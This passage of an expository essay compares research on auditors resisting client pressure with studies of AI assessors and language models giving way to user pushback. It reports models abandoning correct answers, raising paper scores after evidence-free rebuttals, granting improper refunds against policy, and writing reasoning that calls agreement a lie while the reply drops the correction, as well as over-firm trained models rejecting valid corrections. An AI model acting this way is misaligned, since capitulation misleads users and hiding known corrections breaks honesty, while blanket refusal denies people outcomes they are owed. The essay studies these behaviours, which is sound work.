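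Studies of real audits avoid some of these problems but have others. Church, Jenkins and colleagues reviewed research on auditor independence to help readers understand why experiments and archival studies had produced mixed findings. The findings differ partly because experiments measure what an auditor is prepared to accept before negotiations start, while published accounts show only the outcome.

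The missing history between auditor and client may matter most. A partner on a real audit remembers last year's concession, expects to see the CFO again next year, and may have recommended the company's current finance team to the audit committee. If Moore and colleagues are right that moral seduction works gradually, a 20-minute case is poorly suited to detecting it. Researchers would need to follow the same partners and clients over several audits.

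## What helps auditors hold their position

An auditor who rejected every objection would never give in to a CFO, but would be no better at getting the accounts right. Auditors need to resist pressure while staying open to evidence. In the warranty dispute, the auditor should hold the position if the CFO comes back arguing more loudly but without data, and accept a reserve of $3.1 million if the CFO brings failure data that justify it.

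| Auditor | Adjustment sought after meeting the loud CFO | Adjustment sought after meeting the CFO with data |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the position well | $1.4 million | $1.1 million |
| Gives way to pressure | $0.7 million | $1.1 million or less |
| Is stubborn | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |

Only the visit from the CFO with data shows which auditor is stubborn. Most experiments on protecting auditors resemble the loud CFO's visit, in that the evidence favours a correction and the client resists. The researchers treat a larger correction as a better result, so the experiments test firmness reasonably well but provide little evidence about openness. Openness has to be judged mostly from how each protection works.

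### Clear rules and strong audit committees

Ng and Tan (2003), in *Effects of authoritative guidance availability and audit committee effectiveness on auditors' judgments*, asked auditors how they thought a negotiation over an adjustment would end. The adjustment affected whether the client could meet analysts' forecasts. Ng and Tan varied whether authoritative guidance existed and whether the client had an effective audit committee. Guidance mattered more when the committee was ineffective, so each can partly substitute for the other.

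To use invented figures for the warranty dispute, an auditor backed by an effective committee might expect to win $1.2 million with clear guidance and $1.1 million without it. Without such a committee, the same auditor might expect $1.1 million with clear guidance but only $0.6 million without it, so an auditor who has neither is most at risk of giving way.

Accounting guidance does more than an audit committee's support to keep auditors open to correction. If a standard required three years of warranty claims data, the auditor and the CFO could each hold the other to it and check the calculation. A committee that backs the auditor without asking to see the evidence can help the auditor insist on a bad figure as easily as a good one.

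Brown-Liburd and Wright (2011), in *The Effect of Past Client Relationship and Strength of the Audit Committee*, gave 63 experienced audit managers and partners a dispute over writing down inventory. They varied whether the audit committee was strong or weak and whether the client's past negotiating style was contending or compromising. Auditors planned to negotiate hardest when the committee was strong and the client had been contending, and the results were similar in the negotiation phase.

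That is roughly where an auditor needs to be firm. It is also a little worrying, because how a manager behaved last year is weak evidence of what this year's inventory is worth.

Some audit committees support auditors more than others. *Audit Committee Member Support for Proposed Audit Adjustments* (2008) compared 131 American committee members questioned before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act with 241 questioned after it. The later group gave more support to the auditor's proposed adjustment, and the increase came from members who were certified public accountants. The later members also felt more responsible for resolving the issue and were more concerned with accuracy and conservative reporting.

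The law may not have caused all of this, since the accounting scandals that led to it could have changed attitudes too. A committee that always prefers the lower profit would also support an auditor whose proposed correction was too large.

### Rehearsing the client's case

Trotman, Wright and Wright (2005), in *Auditor negotiations*, tested three ways for auditors to prepare. They gave 45 audit managers and partners a case, based on a real one, about inventory that might be obsolete, and randomly assigned each participant to one preparation:

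- playing the client's side in a mock negotiation
- holding a mock negotiation as practice
- thinking explicitly about the client's interests and options

Each auditor then negotiated with someone playing the CFO on the researchers' behalf. Those who had played the client obtained a larger write-down than either of the other groups. All three groups prepared in some way, so the comparison doesn't show whether practice or quiet reflection is better than no preparation.

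The real company later made a large write-down, so the auditors who obtained larger adjustments were probably more accurate as well as firmer. Studies of this kind usually lack such outside evidence of the right answer.

A partner who plays the CFO in the warranty dispute has to defend the $2.0 million reserve, and will soon notice the lack of failure data to support it. The partner may also work out why the CFO cares so much, perhaps because of a profit target or a loan agreement. If the CFO's case is good, the partner may discover that too. Rehearsal therefore seems the most likely of these protections to help with openness, although Trotman and colleagues didn't test it on a case where the client was right.

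The auditors who argued the client's case here conceded less, even though auditors in Koonce's experiments who wrote down reasons for an innocent explanation came to believe it more. Perhaps a weak argument is easier to recognise when someone is arguing against it.

Auditors may learn some of the same lessons from real negotiations. Brown and Johnstone (2009), in *Resolving Disputed Financial Reporting Issues*, had practising auditors negotiate with a computer-simulated client. When the client was high-risk, auditors with less negotiating experience conceded more, accepted a more aggressive figure and were less confident that the result complied with accounting rules. Those with more experience conceded less and reached a more conservative result whatever the client's risk.

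The inexperienced auditors' doubts suggest that they gave way while believing they might be wrong to do so. If they had talked themselves into believing the client, they would probably have felt comfortable with the figure.

However, Brown and Johnstone couldn't randomly assign negotiating experience. Audit firms may send their firmest people to negotiate, or auditors who hate arguments may leave. A conservative result at every client might also reflect a habit of asking for more.

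Agrawal, Wang and Woodliff (2021) write in *External auditors' reliance on management's experts* that past relationships can influence both an auditor's strategy and the eventual settlement. As evidence, they cite *Effect of auditor negotiation experience and client negotiating style on auditors' judgments* (Fu, Tan and Zhang, 2011).

### Changing the auditor

A CFO's threat to replace the audit firm is weaker if the firm has to leave soon anyway. Since June 2016, European Union rules have generally limited an audit firm to ten consecutive years with a listed company or other public-interest entity. The lead partner has to change after seven years. Before the reform, according to van Elten, 24 of the 30 companies in Germany's main share index had kept the same audit firm for at least 16 years.

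*The impact of auditor rotation on auditor-client negotiation* (Wang and Tuttle, 2009) compared negotiations with and without mandatory rotation of audit firms. Under rotation, auditors negotiated less cooperatively, and asset values ended up closer to the auditors' preferences than to the clients'. The two sides also more often failed to agree.

More failures to agree may be acceptable if they mean fewer bad compromises. On a real audit, though, a failure to agree could leave the wrong reserve in the accounts, along with a qualified opinion. Rotation also doesn't obviously make people more open, and people who cooperate less may share less information.

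A new auditor also has to learn the business. Van Elten argues that rotation increases independence but makes auditors less able to detect errors, and his own experiment with students found benefits from keeping the same auditor. In another experiment, by David Piercey and two colleagues, mandatory rotation made auditors less skeptical, according to the Isenberg School of Management. So auditors may defend their findings harder under firm rotation but find fewer errors.

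Changing only the partner also affects how managers negotiate. *The effects of auditor rotation on client management's negotiation strategies* found that managers were less contentious and more accommodating towards a newly rotated partner, and more willing to compromise or solve problems jointly with one they already knew. A new partner might therefore win corrections more easily, but managers could also concede some that are unsupported.

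### Consulting the technical department

Large audit firms have a technical department, sometimes called the national office or professional practice department, that advises partners on difficult accounting questions. *The Effect of Auditors' Communication of the Professional Practice Department Involvement* (MacTavish, 2013) explains that partners must consult it in some circumstances and may choose to in others. Deloitte described its approach as one that "neither breeds nor tolerates 'lone rangers'".

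In the warranty dispute, the partner could ask a technical specialist, who doesn't have to keep the CFO happy, whether six months of claims are enough to estimate failures of the new design. If the specialist says no, the partner gains an argument and someone to back it. If the specialist says yes, the partner should reconsider the $1.4 million. Consultation can help the partner both stay firm and remain open to being wrong, provided the partner describes the facts fairly.

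What the specialist says makes a difference. Ng and Shankar (2010), in *Effects of Technical Department's Advice, Quality Assessment Standards, and Client Justifications*, asked auditors whether they would accept an accounting method the client preferred. Some worked under a professional standard on assessing the quality of the accounting. Without advice from the technical department, the standard had no effect. It made auditors less likely to accept the client's method only when the department explicitly recommended the most appropriate method and the client had a strong justification for its own. (Auditors may need less help to resist a weak justification.)

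The partner then has to decide how to tell the CFO. MacTavish's later study, *Audit negotiations*, gave 169 experienced CFOs and financial officers a dispute with a partner who was either a hands-off "compliance officer" or an expert adviser. The partner either presented the technical department as a higher authority, much like a boss, cited its support as a coalition tactic, or didn't mention it.

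| Partner's usual approach | CFOs' willingness to adjust when the department was a higher authority, compared with coalition tactics |
|---|---|
| Hands-off compliance officer | Higher |
| Expert adviser | Lower |

Presenting the department as a boss also made CFOs less satisfied with the partner. MacTavish, whose dissertation reports results for 154 CFOs, warns that the tactic with the most potential to work could also lose the client. The tactic may have backfired because an expert adviser who suddenly has to obey head office can look less expert.

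Openness also has a drawback. If the partner says that head office has decided, the CFO can't easily argue with the people who made the decision, and good failure data may have no more effect than a bad excuse.

None of this helps if the partner never consults. *The Effect of Audit Standards on Fraud Consultation and Auditor Judgment* (Gold, Knechel and Wallage, 2010) suggests that auditors may avoid consulting because they don't want to give up control of the decision, create extra work or miss a deadline. The paper cites earlier research in which partners rarely referred questions to a formal consultation unit, although they considered its advice very important when they did. Other research it cites found that people often ignore non-binding advice they disagree with.

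Firms could make consultation mandatory and the advice binding. Gold and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 208 Dutch audit managers and partners, who read about a possible fraud discovered near the end of an audit. Auditors were more willing to consult under this strict rule than when consultation was optional and the advice non-binding. But they also judged fraud to be more likely, although the rule contained no information about the client.

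The researchers' analysis suggests that auditors raised their risk assessments to justify consulting. The rule improved consultation by distorting risk assessments, which could lead to a lot of unnecessary audit work. Deadline pressure led managers to raise their assessments of fraud risk and more senior auditors to lower theirs. The senior auditors' reaction is more troubling because a low assessment gives them less reason to consult.

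### Regulators and committee chairs in Britain

The best evidence from real audits comes from comparing British interviews conducted ten years apart. In the earlier interviews, personal and company characteristics were the most important influences. By the later ones, these had become peripheral and enforcement was the strongest influence, according to *Auditor-Client Interactions in the Changed UK Regulatory Environment*. From 2004 a public review panel checked companies' accounts on its own initiative, and a new inspection unit examined audits and published reports on the major firms. Interviewees said the panel kept people "on their toes".

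Enforcement also gave the audit firms' technical departments a stronger incentive to insist on compliance. It may have helped most with the accommodators, who have less reason to bend a rule for a client when an inspector may read the file and the CFO also fears an investigation.

Auditors became firmer but somewhat less open to argument, because the parties followed the accounting standard even when it seemed to conflict with a true and fair view. International standards allowed a company to depart from a rule only in "extremely rare circumstances", so even a sound argument that the rule misled investors was unlikely to succeed. The problem lay more in the rule than in the auditor's conduct, but strict enforcement made a bad rule harder to depart from.

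In the same interviews, the audit committee chair acted as a gatekeeper to the full committee. This lets the partner approach a senior person without calling a meeting, but the other members may hear about a dispute only after the chair, the CFO and the partner have settled it.

The audit committee chair may not hear about the disagreement either, if the partner records a negotiated figure as a revised estimate, which keeps the difference off the list of uncorrected misstatements. An excellent committee that would have supported the auditor may then never be asked.

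### Expectations, intentions and outcomes

Early discussions can also put pressure on auditors. Australian guidance recommends that auditors speak early with management's expert, a specialist the company uses for work such as valuations, to check that the expert's method is suitable. Agrawal and colleagues suspected that clients would then expect auditors to raise no objections once the expert had finished.

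Sixty-nine experienced auditors received a case about a company testing whether its assets had lost value. The result depended on the discount rate, which converts future cash into today's money. A higher rate makes the assets worth less. The expert had used 10.8%, while the audit firm's own valuation specialists recommended 11% to 13% and comparable companies averaged 11.8%. At 11.2% or above, the company would have to record a material loss.

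The researchers varied whether an early conversation had taken place and whether the client had been collaborative or contentious in the past. They asked auditors how likely the client was to accept a correction, on a scale from 0 to 10, and what minimum rate they would accept while still giving a clean opinion.

| Client | Early conversation | Expected willingness to accept a correction | Auditors who insisted on a loss |
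|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | No | 5.50 | 5 of 17 |
| Collaborative | Yes | 4.74 | 7 of 21 |
| Contentious | No | 4.52 | 9 of 16 |
| Contentious | Yes | 2.17 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the conversation lowered the expected willingness from 5.01 to 3.46, but the share of auditors insisting on a loss fell only from 42.4% to 38.9%, which was not a statistically significant change. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the conversation softened auditors' approach to contentious clients, but this rests on a change from nine of 16 auditors to seven of 15. Their statistical test of this effect also reflects the general difference between contentious and collaborative clients.

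They also see motivated reasoning in the nearly 60% of auditors who would accept a rate that avoided the loss. Thirty-five of the 69 chose exactly 11%, the bottom of the range the audit firm's specialists recommended. That rate suits the client, but an unbiased auditor following the US rule on ranges would choose it too. A stronger sign of bias is that 51.6% insisted on a loss when the client was contentious and only 31.6% did when it was collaborative, although the valuation evidence was identical.

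If an auditor can expect more resistance without changing their minimum, evidence about expectations is a poor guide to what ends up in the accounts. The studies of protections measured quite different things:

| Protection | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Clear guidance | The outcome auditors expected |
| Strong audit committee | Auditors' plans, with parallel results in the negotiation |
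| Playing the client's side | The write-down negotiated with a person |
| Negotiating experience | The figure negotiated with a computer |
| Rotation of audit firms | The asset values negotiated, and failures to agree |
| Mandatory consultation | Auditors' stated willingness to consult |
| Citing the technical department | CFOs' stated willingness to adjust |
| Stronger enforcement | How disputes at real companies ended |

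Rehearsal has the best experimental support for changing the outcome, because Trotman and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to rehearse and had them negotiate with a person. Firm rotation also changed negotiated values, and more experienced auditors obtained better figures in *Resolving Disputed Financial Reporting Issues*, though their experience may not have been the cause. A strong audit committee probably affects outcomes too. The evidence on guidance and mandatory consultation covers only what auditors expect or say they would do.

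Enforcement is the only protection in the table with evidence from real accounts, but Britain changed its accounting standards and the role of audit committees in the same decade, so the improvement can't be attributed to enforcement alone. A partner also can't control enforcement or the strength of the client's audit committee, but can ask a colleague to play the auditor, even the day before meeting the CFO.

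## AI assessors when the user disputes the verdict

Fisher could measure how far resistance had moved an auditor only by asking what the auditor would have proposed without it and trusting the answer. A researcher can run the same case on an AI system twice, with and without the objection. The researcher can also clear the conversation and try a different objection, whereas an audit partner would remember the first one. The evidence on AI assessors therefore isolates the effect of pushback better than most of the evidence on auditors, but it comes mainly from quiz questions and simulated users.

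### Verdicts people can argue with

Most AI assessors are large language models, programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and can read a document and write a reply. Some now review scientific papers. In peer review, other researchers judge a paper before a conference or journal decides whether to accept it, and the authors can often answer criticism in a written rebuttal. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI conference AAAI, which had more than 23,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, added one AI-written review to the two human reviews in the first round. It also cites an estimate that language models wrote or altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at several other large AI conferences.

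People still handle most rebuttals, so an author who wants to overturn an AI review usually has to convince a human as well. Customer service may have less of this safeguard, since an airline's AI agent can decide whether a passenger qualifies for a refund, and the passenger can dispute the decision in the next message.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, studied this with a simulated airline. One model played the agent, with a policy document and a bookings database, and another played the customer. In 13 of the tasks, the customer pushed for something the policy didn't allow, and the researchers counted how often the agent gave an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo were about equally likely to complete a task on all five attempts, but customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy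 roughly four times as often.

An agent that refused every request would have had a perfect record on that count, but it would also have denied refunds to every customer who deserved one.

### Two acceptance rates

An AI grader may raise a mark after a complaint for a good reason or a bad one, and the user may get the same polite reply either way. Sycophancy under rebuttal is when the model changes its verdict because the user objected, without evidence or an argument that justifies the change. The model updates properly when it changes the verdict because the user supplied a new fact or a sound argument, or because it rechecked the work after the complaint and found its own mistake.

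Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, separately measured how often a model accepts a challenge when its first answer was right and when it was wrong. The first rate should be as low as possible, and the second should be high.

An invented example shows why both are necessary. Three AI graders each receive 100 appeals. In 50 of them the original grade was right, and in the other 50 it was wrong and the student is asking for the correct grade.

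| Grader | Accepted when the grade was right | Accepted when the grade was wrong | Total accepted | Correct grades afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Erratic | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Rigid | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 10 | 50 |

A university that counted only successful appeals couldn't tell the careful grader from the erratic one. If it checked only how often students overturned a correct grade, the careful and rigid graders would look the same. The gap between the two rates is more informative, at 60 percentage points for the careful grader and zero for the other two, whose appeals process does no good.

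These rates count a challenge as valid if the challenger is right, even if the challenger gave no reason. If a student writes only that question 4 should be marked correct, and it should, the challenge counts as valid, though an auditor would say the student had supplied no evidence. The grader can still accept the challenge properly by rechecking question 4 and finding the error, but the acceptance rate doesn't show whether the grader rechecked.

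### The same argument in two settings

Kim and Khashabi asked why language models seem to be decent judges of other people's arguments but poor defenders of their own answers. They drew 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five collections, covering subjects from common sense to medicine, and had a range of models answer them with step-by-step reasoning. Then they looked for disagreements. If DeepSeek V3 answered A and GPT-4.1 answered C, they could use GPT-4.1's reasoning to challenge DeepSeek V3. The challenges were therefore honest attempts to answer the question rather than arguments written to mislead. The challenged model's original answer was right in about half the disputes.

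The researchers presented the challenge to each model in two settings. In one, they sent it as a follow-up message after the model's answer. In the other, they showed the model its original answer and the challenger's answer side by side and asked it to choose the more accurate one. They also tried making the follow-up shorter or more casual.

They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and there are newer ones. The table gives averages across all eight.

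| How the challenge arrived | Accepted when the first answer was right | Accepted when the first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with full reasoning | 31% | 56% |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| Follow-up with about half the reasoning cut | 34% | 52% |
| Follow-up with only the answer, neutrally worded | 16% | 32% |
| "Are you sure?" plus the user's answer | 43% | 65% |
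| "The answer should be" plus the user's answer | 76% | 93% |

Seven of the eight models accepted the same counterargument more often when it came as a follow-up than when it appeared in a side-by-side comparison, while GPT-4o mini did the opposite. Llama 3.3 70B gave up a right answer 80% of the time after a follow-up and 43% in a comparison. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 24% and 13%.

Kim and Khashabi suggest that a user who wants to correct a model should start a new session and present the disagreement as an evaluation. An organisation could handle appeals the same way, by giving both sides of the case to a fresh copy of the model. This may help less than it seems to. When the models saw both sides together, they accepted wrong challenges less often, by 14 points, but they also accepted correct ones less often, by 11 points. They became harder to persuade overall and only slightly better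 at telling good arguments from bad.

Detailed reasoning persuaded the models even when it was wrong. When their first answer was right, they accepted a wrong answer 16% of the time if the challenge gave only the answer, and 45% of the time if it included full reasoning. An auditor who reads a fluent account of why a redesigned product should fail less often is in a similar position. The quality of the reasoning mattered somewhat. In a sample of 319 disputes, another model scored both arguments on a 25-point scale. Successful challenges scored an average of 0.9 points higher than the original reasoning, while failed challenges scored 2.6 points lower.

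Two of the follow-ups without reasoning give the clearest evidence of social pressure. Both gave the model only an answer, such as C. The neutrally worded version overturned 16% of right answers, while the flat assertion overturned 76%. The flat assertion gave the model no more information about the question. The model may have treated such certainty as a sign that the speaker had the answer key, which would be reasonable in a quiz but a serious mistake in a dispute over a refund.

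Accepting challenges at these rates helps only if fewer than about 60% of the disputed verdicts were right. Suppose people dispute 100 verdicts with full reasoning, and half of the verdicts were right. If the assessor accepts 45% of the challenges to right verdicts and 66% of the challenges to wrong ones, about 61 verdicts end up right, an improvement of 11. If 90 had been right at the start, only about 56 would be right afterwards. People who receive a wrong verdict are probably more likely to appeal, but if an appeal takes ten seconds to type, many people who received a right one will appeal too.

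The models seldom apologised when they gave way. They reworked or dropped their original reasoning to fit the user's answer, much as an audit partner may record a negotiated figure as a revised estimate.

### Confident replies to reviewers

Peer review resembles an auditor's work more than a quiz does, because scoring a paper takes judgment and there is no answer key. Wang and colleagues took 100 papers submitted to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. They chose 25 from each of four groups, ranging from rejected papers to those selected for talks. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 reviewed the papers and scored them from 0 to 10. Each model then received a rebuttal that confidently disputed its criticisms but offered no new evidence.

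Scores rose for 81% of the papers and fell for none, though the caption of the paper's own chart gives the share that rose as 89% of cases. The average rise was 0.53 points, with 0.42 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.65 for GPT 5.1. Rejected papers gained about as much as the best ones.

Human reviewers also raise their scores after a rebuttal. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) compared the final ICLR scores with earlier ones they had saved before the conference website overwrote them.

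| | AI referees, rebuttals without evidence | Human reviews, ICLR 2024 | Human reviews, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score rose | 81% of papers | 17% | 23% |
| Score fell | None | 1% | 1% |
| Average change | +0.53 | +0.28 | +0.37 |

The human and AI reviewers differed less in their average score change than in the percentage who raised their scores. Most human reviewers kept their score, but those who raised it did so by about 1.7 points, while the AI referees made many small increases. The human reviewers had little choice but to take large steps, because their form allowed only the scores 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10.

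This comparison is unfair to the AI referees in one respect, because some of the human reviewers' firmness was probably inattention rather than resistance to the rebuttal. In 2025, only 39% of the reviewers who kept their score took part in the discussion with the authors, compared with 87% of those who raised it.

In another respect, the comparison makes the AI referees look better than they should. Real authors can supply new experiments and correct misunderstandings, so part of the human increase was deserved, whereas the AI referees had no new evidence to respond to. Kargaran and colleagues found that scores tended to rise when rebuttals gave evidence-backed clarifications and to stay the same when the defence was vague. But a reviewer's own first score and the other reviewers' scores predicted changes better than anything the authors wrote. Reviewers' scores also moved closer together,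 and the average disagreement fell by about a tenth. Some of that is sensible, because another expert's reading is information about the paper, and some may come from a wish to agree. The data are correlational and can't separate the two.

The AI experiment did not test good rebuttals, so it is hard to judge how serious the 0.53-point increase from rebuttals without evidence is. It would look like a minor flaw if a decisive new result raised scores by three points, but if such a result also added only 0.53, the scores would hardly depend on what the rebuttals said. The researchers also did not establish whether the original criticisms were fair, so some increases could have corrected reviews that were too harsh. That is unlikely to explain much, since the increase was about the same for strong and weak papers and a rebuttal without evidence gave the model little help in finding its own mistakes.

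Half a point can matter to an author. At ICLR, which accepts about 30% of submissions, nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30% before the rebuttals had dropped out of it afterwards. If every author wrote an equally confident rebuttal, much of the effect on the ranking would cancel out. But if some authors conceded fair points, the confident ones would have an advantage over them.

### When the user keeps going

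A single rebuttal is mild pressure compared with a CFO who raises the redesign at every meeting. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) tested more recent models against a persistent user, played by another AI model. The user believed something false, such as that traffic lights use weight sensors in the road, and could never concede the point. On each turn, the model playing the user read the latest reply, chose one of 24 tactics, most of them known fallacies, and wrote a new one-sentence challenge. Each conversation lasted up to 25 turns.

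The researchers used 100 questions based on a factual mistake and 100 based on a stereotype. They counted a collapse only if the model asserted the false claim as a general truth in its own voice, so partial concessions didn't count.

| Model | False facts, within 5 turns | False facts, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
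| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model didn't know the right answer at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, which may have helped or hurt its own result, but a human who checked 100 of the verdicts agreed with 88.

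All four models resisted pushback much better on stereotypes. Tang and colleagues suggest that safety training explicitly penalises endorsing a stereotype, while no similar training teaches a model to defend a plain fact against someone who keeps denying it. If they are right, good behaviour on sensitive topics is weak evidence that a model will defend a grade or an estimate.

Few people argue with an AI about traffic lights for 25 turns, but a student who needs two more marks might argue that long with an AI assessor, which has no other commitments that would end the discussion. A deploying organisation could cap the number of exchanges, which would keep the collapse rate nearer the five-turn figures, though those are already high. The opponent's skill also mattered. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 50% of the false facts within five turns against an adaptive user, but on 20% against a fixed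 script. Older tests with scripted objections may therefore have made models look firmer than they are.

Models weakened their positions after 44% of emotional appeals and 20% of appeals to logic. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals when a model was already weakening its position.

### Do the models know they are giving way?

Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, which gives researchers a record they never had for audit partners. Tang and colleagues examined that reasoning when models collapsed. For false facts, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 83% of the collapses by Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in half of those by Claude Sonnet 5. In the traffic-light case, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out.

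The researchers conclude that the model chooses to please the user. If so, it would resemble the partner who privately believes the reserve should be $3.4 million but signs off on $2.0 million. The comparison needs some caution, because a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable record of what produced its answer, and a model can mention a fact without relying on it.

In August, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) reported what looks like the opposite result in *Talked Out of the Truth*. They tested five models on questions about images, such as clock faces and pathology slides, and kept only the questions each model had answered correctly. When a user then asserted a wrong answer, the reasoning and the final answer almost always gave way together. Both findings can be true, because Tang and colleagues checked whether the right fact still appeared anywhere in the reasoning, while Islam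 and colleagues checked whether the model gave way to the user in its reasoning. If a model noted the correct time on the clock and then decided to go along with the user, its reasoning would count as containing the right fact in the first study and as giving way in the second.

Islam and colleagues also tried to correct the answers that models had changed under pressure. They took cases in which a model had yielded to every kind of pressure, replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written beforehand, and let it answer again with the user's objection still in view. This corrected 79% of the wrong answers on mathematics problems but only 31% on pathology images. Restoring the reasoning helps more in mathematics because the answers depend on several steps of working, while a yes-or-no reading of a slide has less working to restore.

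Their experiment also bears on whether it helps to record an estimate before hearing from the manager, which the audit research left open. In one version, the user's wrong claim came with the question. In the other, it came after the model had answered, with that answer and its reasoning still visible. The table shows how often each model adopted the user's wrong answer, averaged over five kinds of pressure.

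| Model | Claim came with the question | Claim came after the model had answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17% | 24% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 54% |

Grok 4.2 was much better at resisting pushback after it had committed to an answer, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was easier to move. The second version also asked the model to reconsider, which is itself a form of pressure, so timing isn't the only difference. Still, an organisation can't assume that a model will defend a verdict just because it has already written it down.

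As in the quiz experiment, flatly stating the wrong answer generally worked best, ahead of claims of authority, appeals to what other people think and displays of certainty.

### Where the newer models hold

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested some of the strongest models available in September. A simulated user sent five messages about an everyday dispute. In one dispute, the user pressed for a complaint accusing a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose. The researchers scored how well the model resisted pressure separately from how well it updated on evidence. The model should keep saying that the motive was unproven if the user merely insisted, but change its mind if the user produced a verified message in which the colleague admitted doing it on purpose.

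Under an ordinary prompt, Grok 4.6 failed 26% of the 390 sycophancy scenarios and GPT-6 Astra 27%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed 42%, GLM 5.3 failed 55% and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64%. Giving in to pressure was the most common fault. About two-thirds of the failures were minor, such as one overgenerous clause in an otherwise sound reply. The rates probably overstate how often the models fail in everyday use, particularly for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that DeepSeek had failed.

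Nearly all the failures (94%) came after the first reply. These models usually reach a defensible verdict at first and soften it later. They softened their verdicts most often in disputes about family and friends, and least often in those about science and technology.

Across all runs, no model failed the rule on updating with evidence. This is encouraging, but it may also mean that the evidence was too easy to recognise, since a verified confession is about as clear as evidence gets. An assessor's harder cases involve evidence that is relevant but may not be enough, such as six months of failure data for a new product.

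Pulipaka and colleagues tested system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. When the prompt told models to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failure rate fell from 27% to 3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64% to 7%. Kimi K3 still had the highest rate, at 22%. The models still changed their views when given evidence, but they became colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash ignored or misdescribed what users had told it about their feelings in 42% of the scenarios designed to test this, up from 5.5%. A prompt that also asked for proportionate warmth avoided that problem in the four models that received it, but their sycophancy failure rates were 5 to 18 percentage points higher than under the accuracy prompt. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate, for example, was 25% instead of 7%. The researchers had tuned this prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

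### Training a model to resist and to accept

Developers can also change the model itself, most obviously by rewarding it for standing firm. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) show what can go wrong. They asked models multiple-choice questions that tested either professional knowledge or safe behaviour. Models that answered correctly then faced three rounds of arguments for a wrong answer, while those that answered incorrectly faced three rounds of arguments for the right one. The researchers measured the same two acceptance rates that Kim and Khashabi used.

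The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies with one marked as better to make the better kind more likely. In the resist-only version, the better reply always refuted a misleading argument. The balanced version added pairs in which the better reply accepted a correct argument. For comparison, they prompted the original model to accept correct information and be wary of the rest.

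| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge: wrong challenges accepted | Knowledge: correct challenges accepted | Safety: wrong challenges accepted | Safety: correct challenges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97% | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| With the cautious prompt | 95% | 99% | 81% | 87% |
| After resist-only training | 7% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| After balanced training | 74% | 89% | 14% | 70% |

A test that used only misleading challenges would rank the resist-only model first by a wide margin, but on the safety questions that model accepted only about one correct challenge in a hundred. If a benefits office used an assessor with that record, about 99 of every 100 people it had wrongly refused would lose their appeal.

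Balanced training worked well on the safety questions, where the model kept most of its willingness to accept corrections and stopped giving in to most of the misleading arguments. On the knowledge questions, it still abandoned 74% of its right answers, but it had begun to distinguish corrections from misleading arguments. The gap between how often it accepted each grew from 2 percentage points to 16.

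The test itself accounts for part of the difficulty. Every challenge, true or false, began by stating what the correct answer "actually" was, and another model wrote the arguments on both sides. A small model that doesn't know the subject has little basis for choosing between them. An auditor in that position would ask for documents, but these models couldn't, so the experiment measures how well they judge an argument and not whether they would look for evidence. Llama 3.1 8B was also trained on the same kinds of argument it later faced, and a real user might argue quite differently.

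A model can be stubborn without being specially trained to be. GPT-4o, the most capable of the nine models in the study, gave up only 12% of its right answers on the safety questions, but it also accepted only 26% of the valid corrections. Tan and colleagues think that larger models rely more on their existing knowledge. On the knowledge questions, GPT-4o accepted 85% of the valid corrections, a smaller share than most of the smaller models accepted, but still gave up half of its right answers.

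An organisation that deploys an overly firm assessor may be slow to notice the problem, because there is no record of a customer who deserved a refund but gave up after the second refusal. Improper refunds, by contrast, show up in its accounts, and somebody will eventually ask about them.

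## AI agents in the auditor's position, and how far the parallel holds

A CFO can raise the same objections to an AI agent's audit estimates as to a junior auditor's. Wang put agents in that position in an experiment, which is the source of the earlier example of the $850,000 allowance for doubtful accounts.

### Nine models and a CFO who disagrees

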